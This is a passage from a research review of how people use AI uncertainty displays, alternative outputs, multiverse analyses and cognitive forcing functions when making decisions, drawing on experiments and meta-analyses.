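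With the best setting, players scored about 30% higher than people without help and over 2% higher than the AI alone. This is one of the few clear cases in which people improved on a model that was much better than they were without help. But players couldn't choose the faded squares, so they never had to judge whether to trust the AI about those squares. The experiment is therefore better evidence for limiting people's options than for showing them uncertainty and letting them decide.

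### Second opinions and highlighting

Another way to signal doubt is to show what a different model recommends. *Does More Advice Help?* (Zhuoran Lu, Dakuo Wang and Ming Yin, 2024) reports three experiments on this. When a second opinion always appeared beside the AI's recommendation, people followed wrong recommendations less often but also rejected correct ones more often. This happened whether the second opinion came from another person or another AI model. When people could decide when to ask another person for a second opinion, they sometimes relied less on wrong recommendations without rejecting more correct ones.

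A dissenter in Tsuchiya and Baba's panels of AI advisers had a similar effect. A second opinion that appears every time can therefore do no more than make people warier.

Highlighting shows which part of an output is doubtful, so people don't have to distrust all of it. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested it with 30 programmers in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*. The programmers used an AI's code suggestions with no highlights, with highlights on the tokens the AI was least likely to generate, or with highlights on the tokens another model predicted a programmer would edit.

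In a study of AI code suggestions, programmers worked faster and made more targeted changes when the tokens they were most likely to edit were highlighted. Highlighting tokens the model had given a low probability was no better than no highlighting, probably because a low probability often reflects a choice that doesn't matter. For example, a model may split its probability between the variable names "total" and "sum", but the code works with either. A strength of the study is that it included people who saw the same suggestions without highlights.

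Showing a model's confidence can work better when the highlighted item is a fact. In an experiment by Sofia Eleni Spatharioti and colleagues, people researched products using a language model, with colours marking how confident it was in parts of its answers. The colours helped people notice wrong information and make more accurate decisions. Uncertainty about a car's cargo space is more likely to indicate an error than uncertainty about a variable's name, because the cargo space has only one correct value.

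### Do people improve on the model?

In experiments, people working with AI usually do better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

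In a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people working with AI scored an average of 0.64 standard deviations higher than people working alone, but 0.23 lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Results did not differ significantly between experiments in which the AI displayed its confidence and those in which it didn't. The paper suggests that researchers put less emphasis on whether displaying confidence helps.

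The evidence doesn't fully support that advice. The analysis compared experiments that also varied in their tasks, participants and models, so the effects of good and bad confidence displays could have cancelled out. Li and colleagues' results show how much the quality of the scores can matter. The analysis is stronger evidence that merely adding a confidence score doesn't reliably improve decisions.

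Most of these experiments predate the wide use of current language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore repeated the exercise for generative AI in October 2026, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pattern is much the same:

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
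| People with AI compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the newer analysis come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so most studies of generative AI still lack a baseline needed for a fair test. The analysis links explanations to a larger advantage over people alone, but it reports no result for displays of confidence. Results were better on both comparisons when the person and the AI did different parts of the task. These links are exploratory, because studies that split the work may also have differed in other ways.

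### Why the results are mixed

Poor calibration explains some of the failures. In Li and colleagues' first experiment, people lost almost half of the possible gain when scores were too high or too low by an average of ten points. But poor calibration can't explain all the failures. In Cresswell and colleagues' first trial, the conformal sets contained the correct label about as often as intended, yet people using them did worse than the model on two of the three tasks.

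A better explanation for those two tasks is that people had too little knowledge that the model lacked. In the invented example, the confidence scores improved accuracy by five points because the person was right 60% of the time on questions where the model was guessing. If the person were right only 50% of the time on those questions, switching to their own answer would gain nothing, and even perfectly calibrated scores wouldn't help. Someone with no knowledge of their own should follow the model's answer to a yes-or-no question whether its confidence is 51% or 99%, unless they can look for more information.

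The trials and the 2024 meta-analysis fit this explanation. People with sets beat the model only on the object task, where people without help also beat it. In the meta-analysis, combining people and AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone when people were better than the AI, and a loss of 0.54 relative to the AI alone when the AI was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time in both tasks:

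| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identify birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are good at a task also seem to be better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, uncertainty displays may be most useful to experts, but most participants in the trials of confidence scores and sets had no special expertise in the task. Letting people overrule models would also reduce accuracy more often as models overtake people at a task.

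Easy cases also reduce a display's average benefit, because warnings can't improve a decision that people would get right anyway. If a display raises accuracy by 20 points, but only in the hardest 10% of cases, overall accuracy rises by two points. To detect a rise from 79% to 81% reliably, a study would need more than 6,000 independent decisions for each display. Studies that report only an average could easily miss it. On Zhang and colleagues' easy images, longer lists were even harmful, because they added wrong labels to a correct answer. An interface could avoid this by showing a single answer when the model is confident and alternatives only when it isn't, which conformal sets do to some extent.

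People may also need to see when a model was right to learn what its confidence means. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Studies in which participants learned the outcomes of their decisions had somewhat better results than those in which they didn't, though the evidence is tentative. Explanations were associated with gains when people received this feedback and with losses when they didn't.

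Feedback may not improve decisions much. Participants in Li and colleagues' second experiment received it and still did no better overall, though it came with an explicit statement about the AI's calibration, which may have put them off the AI's correct advice. Participants in both of Cresswell and colleagues' trials saw the correct answer after every response. Fact-checkers and doctors often wait much longer to learn whether they were right, if they ever do, so prediction sets may help them less than they helped those participants.

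## Do people use alternative outputs to test their reading or to confirm it?

The trials of prediction sets used tasks with correct answers, so researchers could count mistakes. An official who groups citizens' questions has no correct answer to check against, and has to decide what each group means and whether to trust it. Seeing several groupings might lead the official to question a first impression, which Meier and Glinka hoped for but did not test. It might also make it easier to find a grouping that fits that impression.

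### Who decides what a cluster means?

A clustering program can show that 200 questions lie close together in an embedding. One person who reads some of them might decide that they express worry about hospitals, while another might read the same questions as a complaint about public spending. On the interpretive view, a clustering or map is a suggestion, and a person has to supply its meaning.

Bowker and Star (1999), in *Sorting Things Out*, make a similar argument about classification in general, using cases such as the international list of diseases and the racial categories of apartheid South Africa. They argue that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". They consider this unavoidable and not bad in itself, but still an ethical choice, and one that people rarely notice once the categories are established.

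One example is the US government's 1997 decision to let people choose more than one race in its data collection. People who identified as multiracial marched on Washington over the issue. Many African American and Hispanic civil rights groups opposed the option because they feared it would hide distinctions that mattered for policy. Better data could not have settled this dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what the categories should make visible.

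In *Topicalizer* (2020), Baumer and colleagues designed a display of topic models more to help scholars interpret and reinterpret texts than to give a definitive list of topics. They developed it over several months with a sociologist who was studying blogs by parents of children on the autism spectrum, then applied it to a 19th-century writer's diaries with a scholar of English literature. They argue that accuracy scores can't show whether such a tool is good, because a high-scoring model may still be useless to the scholar. Work with only two scholars can't show that the display generally leads readers to revise their interpretations.

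Some scholars worry that the algorithm will end up directing their reading. *Scholastic* (2022) presents a tool that addresses this by letting the scholar's own labels constrain the clusters. This keeps the scholar in charge, but because the clusters already reflect those labels, they are weak evidence that the labels are good.

The interpretive view also has limits, because many readings include claims that anyone can check. If the official concludes that the 200 questions show parents' worries about hospitals, a colleague can count how many mention children or hospitals, and if few do, the reading is wrong. In *Position*, Biecek and Samek (2024) combine the two views when they discuss explanations of a model's decisions. They argue that a decision may have several equally valid explanations rather than one "true explanation", but they also want developers to use explanations to question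 models and find their faults.

Analyses of data can be wrong in the same way. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes a method that has AI agents analyse the same data in many ways, then screens the analyses for validity. One published paper's own choice of cases failed this screening because it depended on something the treatment could have changed. A study of job training would have this flaw if it compared wages only among people who found work, since the training may have affected who found work.

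### Twenty looks at random data

People who look at many outputs are likely to see patterns that arose by chance. Zgraggen (2018), in *Towards Accessible Data Analysis*, illustrates this with Jean, an imaginary charity worker who wants to know whether thank-you gifts persuade new donors to give again. Jean checks ten years of records, which contain only random data. About half the new donors return in most years, but noticeably more return in the year the gift was a USB drive, so Jean decides to send that expensive gift again. The difference is statistically significant when tested on its own (p = 0.028), but not after correcting for all ten comparisons (p = 0.306).

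If each look has a probability α of showing a false pattern, and the n looks are independent, then:

Chance of at least one false pattern = 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

With a 5% false-positive rate and 20 looks, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. But alternative maps and clusterings usually come from the same data, so they are not independent. The chance depends on how much they overlap:

| How the 20 outputs are related | Chance of at least one false pattern |
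|---|---|
| All 20 are identical | 5% |
| Four sets of five identical outputs | 19% |
| Ten identical pairs | 40% |
| All 20 are independent | 64% |
| No two outputs ever show a false pattern together | 100% |

Similar outputs therefore reduce the chance of seeing a false pattern. But when a false pattern does occur, it appears in many outputs, so it looks confirmed.

The 5% rate also depends on the user having decided in advance what to look for and how strong it had to be. Someone who scans each map for anything interesting makes many comparisons, so the true rate could be much higher.

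These errors can happen without bias, but a prior belief makes them more harmful. Suppose an official wrongly expects people in different regions to ask different questions. With 20 independent maps, the official has a 64% chance of finding at least one that seems to show the difference, and may then ignore the others.

Pu and Kay (2018), in *The garden of forking paths in visualization*, relate such problems to what the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call the "garden of forking paths", the set of all the analyses a researcher could reasonably have done. A researcher who runs only one analysis can still be misled if different data would have led them to choose a different one. Pu and Kay also cite the statistician John Tukey's warning that treating exploratory findings as confirmed is "destructively foolish".

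### How many insights are false?

Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, measured how often people mistake noise for a finding. They asked 28 students to explore data about shoppers or sleep habits for up to 15 minutes and write down any reliable observations. The researchers had generated the data, so they knew which relationships were real.

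The students wrote down 155 usable observations. On average, 37.5% of a student's observations were correct. When students claimed to have found something, they were wrong 74% of the time on average, but they were almost never wrong when they reported that there was nothing to find.

The students' 74% error rate depends partly on how the researchers built the shopping data. Its 12 variables form 66 pairs, only six of which were related, so someone who named pairs at random would be wrong about 91% of the time. The students probably did better than guessing, and their error rate might have been lower in data with more real relationships.

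The researchers then turned the observations into statistical tests. Running these tests on the data the students had explored produced more false findings than running them on new data. The original data worked about as well as new data when the researchers corrected for every comparison a student had made, including those that led to no observation. To reconstruct these comparisons, a researcher watched a recording of the session with each student, which showed where the student had looked, and asked what the student had been looking for. Everyday software can't do this, but it could record which outputs a user opened before choosing one.

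The students also had little reason to be cautious. In *Odds and Insights*, Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) point out that people may report as many findings as they can if they aren't penalized for errors. In their own experiment, 180 people could earn bonuses for good decisions. Each screen had 12, 16 or 20 charts, one per sales region, and each chart was based on the profits of 20 of that region's 200 stores. People marked the regions they thought were profitable on average, gaining 50 points for each correct mark and losing 150 for each false one.

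Showing uncertainty reduced false claims but did not eliminate them. People who saw only a dot for each store made more false claims than a statistical test with no correction for multiple comparisons. Those who saw a confidence interval or a probability curve for the average made fewer than the uncorrected test, but more than a test with a standard correction.

People did not become stricter when they saw more charts. Sarma and colleagues interpret this as a likely failure to adjust for the number of comparisons, but that may be unfair to the participants. The points for each region were added up, so the best decision about one region did not depend on how many others were on the screen. The number of charts would matter more to someone who reported only the most striking one.

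Neither experiment involved anything participants already believed, so the results show how often people mistake noise for a finding, but not how often they look for evidence to support a theory they favour.

### Reporting every reasonable analysis

Multiverse analysis, which Sara Steegen and colleagues proposed in 2016, is one safeguard against selective choice. The analyst lists the reasonable options for each decision, runs every combination and reports how the conclusion changes.

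Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, use the example of a paper that claimed hurricanes with feminine names cause more deaths. A multiverse analysis later showed that the claim depended on choices such as whether to remove outliers. Five such decisions, with 2, 2, 2, 6 and 3 options, give 144 combinations, and adding two decisions about unusual storms raises the total to 1,728.

*Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) reports a multiverse of 3,072 combinations for an earlier study with four outcomes. Only six combinations (0.2%) matched the original study on all four. This is less damaging than it sounds because matching four outcomes at once is a strict test. If each outcome matched independently in 21% of the combinations, all four would match in only about 0.2%. It is more worrying that, for some outcomes, many combinations supported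 the opposite of the original claim.

Linde and colleagues describe two common displays. A density plot shows how often each result occurs but leaves out the choices that produced it. It can also create an "illusion of probability", because readers may assume the most frequent result is the most likely to be true. A specification curve sorts the results from lowest to highest and marks the choices behind each one in a grid below, but it becomes unreadable with many combinations. Linde and colleagues propose a decision tree that keeps only the most influential choices. *Boba* (2020) presents an interactive tool in which users select results and see which choices contributed to them. Critics object that such tools leave interpretation to the reader.

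A multiverse can mislead if it mixes good and bad analyses. In 2025, Ganslmeier and Vlandas ran 3.6 billion combinations of analysis choices and concluded that findings in political science were fragile. Auspurg objected that many of the combinations were unjustified, for example because they violated the assumptions of the statistical method. The results were more stable without most of these. Another researcher calls it "manufacturing of doubt" when people present a multiverse in a way that plays down the choices behind its results.

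Researchers usually run a multiverse on someone else's published study, as *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) points out, and its results then appear to settle the question. The paper recommends that the original authors run one themselves, ideally with a preregistered plan. Preregistration would also make it harder to choose the combinations after seeing the results.

AI has made alternative analyses much easier to produce. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) describes AI agents that analyse the same data with different models and assigned personas. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), the agents' results varied about as much as those of human analysts, and the choice of model and persona could steer the results even when the analyses were sound. Someone who wants a particular answer could therefore run many agents and publish only the most convenient result.

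The same method would suit a taxonomy. An official could ask which configurations keep the asthma questions together. The official might learn that the questions separate whenever the program uses a particular language model, and could then judge whether that model suits the data. This would be more useful than learning that the questions stay together in 70% of the outputs.

### What readers do with alternatives

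*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, November 2026) tested a multiverse display on 48 novice analysts. An AI agent had analysed whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and whether group size affects which capuchin monkeys win fights. For each question, analysis choices that experts considered reasonable produced nine results, some positive and some negative.

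Participants first gave an estimate and a range of plausible values. For one question they then saw a single result, always the lowest or highest of the nine. For the other they saw either three results (the lowest, median and highest) or all nine, in a specification curve. Afterwards they gave a new estimate without looking at the results. The researchers calculated how much a result had influenced them:

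Weight of advice = (new estimate − first estimate) / (result shown − first estimate)

Someone who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and ends at 6 has given that result a weight of 0.6.

| Measure | Change when people saw several results | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weight given to an extreme result | −0.28 | −0.41 to −0.15 |
| Distance of the new estimate from the median result, in standard deviations | −0.95 | −1.78 to −0.10 |
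| Width of the plausible range, as a share of the scale | +0.02 | −0.02 to 0.05 |
| Time spent looking at the results | +138 seconds | 103 to 173 |
| Load from the difficulty of the task (1 to 9) | +0.67 | 0.24 to 1.09 |
| Load from the way the display presented it (1 to 9) | +0.41 | 0.01 to 0.80 |
| Effort that helps learning (1 to 9) | +0.18 | −0.15 to 0.51 |

People relied less on an extreme result when they could also see other results. But this doesn't show that their judgement improved, because nobody knows the right answer and the median isn't necessarily closer to it. The design also favoured the display with several results, because the single result was always an extreme one and anyone who believed it moved away from the median. Showing the median alone might have kept people just as close to it as showing several results did.

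Few people thought of alternatives without help. When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific different model or variable to control for. Seeing all nine results reduced reliance on extremes only slightly more than seeing three, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Three well-chosen results may therefore be enough to show that an analysis could have produced a different result.

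The participants' comments are the most direct evidence here on whether people test or confirm their views. Seven said seeing several results made them less certain, five settled on the median and four looked for the one correct analysis. Only one described choosing the analysis that best matched their beliefs, though others may have done so without noticing or admitting it. People who saw a single result gave it somewhat less weight when it contradicted their first estimate, but this difference was uncertain too.

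These comments also show why researchers need more than one measure of reflection, since a person can feel more thoughtful without changing their conclusion, or change it without much thought. One participant said that having no definitive answer made them "pause and think about my decisions", but the plausible range hardly widened on average, and the increase in effort that helps learning was small and uncertain.

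*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to open questions such as "Should we fear death?" Its interface shows the decisions behind a language model's answer, for example whether death is total annihilation or a transition to something else. Users can change a decision and see the result. Fifteen people tried it on philosophy, poetry or rules for how an AI should respond to risky requests. The philosophy participants wrote an essay with help from ChatGPT, then revised it after using the interface.

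Participants said the interface helped them see the decisions behind an answer and explore alternatives. The researchers also examined the essays and other texts that participants produced, which is better evidence of reflection than comments alone. But every participant did the task first without the interface, for example with an ordinary chatbot, and then with it. People often improve an essay just by returning to it, so the study can't separate the interface's effect from that of a second attempt.

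### Making people think before they see the answer

An interface can slow people down instead of showing them more outputs. Cognitive forcing functions are features that interrupt quick judgements and make people think, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

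Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. With the forcing designs, participants had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own decision first and then revise it.

| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
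| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think first made them much better at resisting the AI's wrong suggestions, but not more accurate overall. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the figures imply that accuracy on the questions it got right fell from about 72% to 67%. They apparently rejected some good advice too. On the questions the AI got wrong, they still did worse than people who had no AI.

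Making an initial decision is similar to stating a hypothesis before looking at the outputs. Asking for an initial decision did not differ significantly from the other two forcing designs, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked every participant for an estimate beforehand, so their study can't show what effect this had either.

One of the designs with immediate suggestions also showed the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure. People did no better with this design than with an explanation alone. In Li and colleagues' experiment, telling people that an AI was overconfident led them to reject both wrong and correct suggestions. General warnings may therefore make people warier without helping them find the errors.

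Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and they tended to perform worse when the AI was wrong if they were using designs they liked and trusted more. A designer who relies on satisfaction ratings could therefore remove the features that prevent the most mistakes. However, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which studies AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can increase workload and harm performance.

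Buçinca and colleagues' results give mixed evidence that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy mental effort, which they measured with a questionnaire. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy mental effort, but only from 3% to 6% among the others, which was not a significant change. On the easier task of finding the ingredient to replace, both groups improved by similar amounts.

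Stating a hypothesis first also helps even if it doesn't change how people think. If an official writes down the themes they expect before opening any clusterings, a colleague can later see which themes came from the outputs instead. The colleague can then test those themes on questions the official hasn't yet seen.
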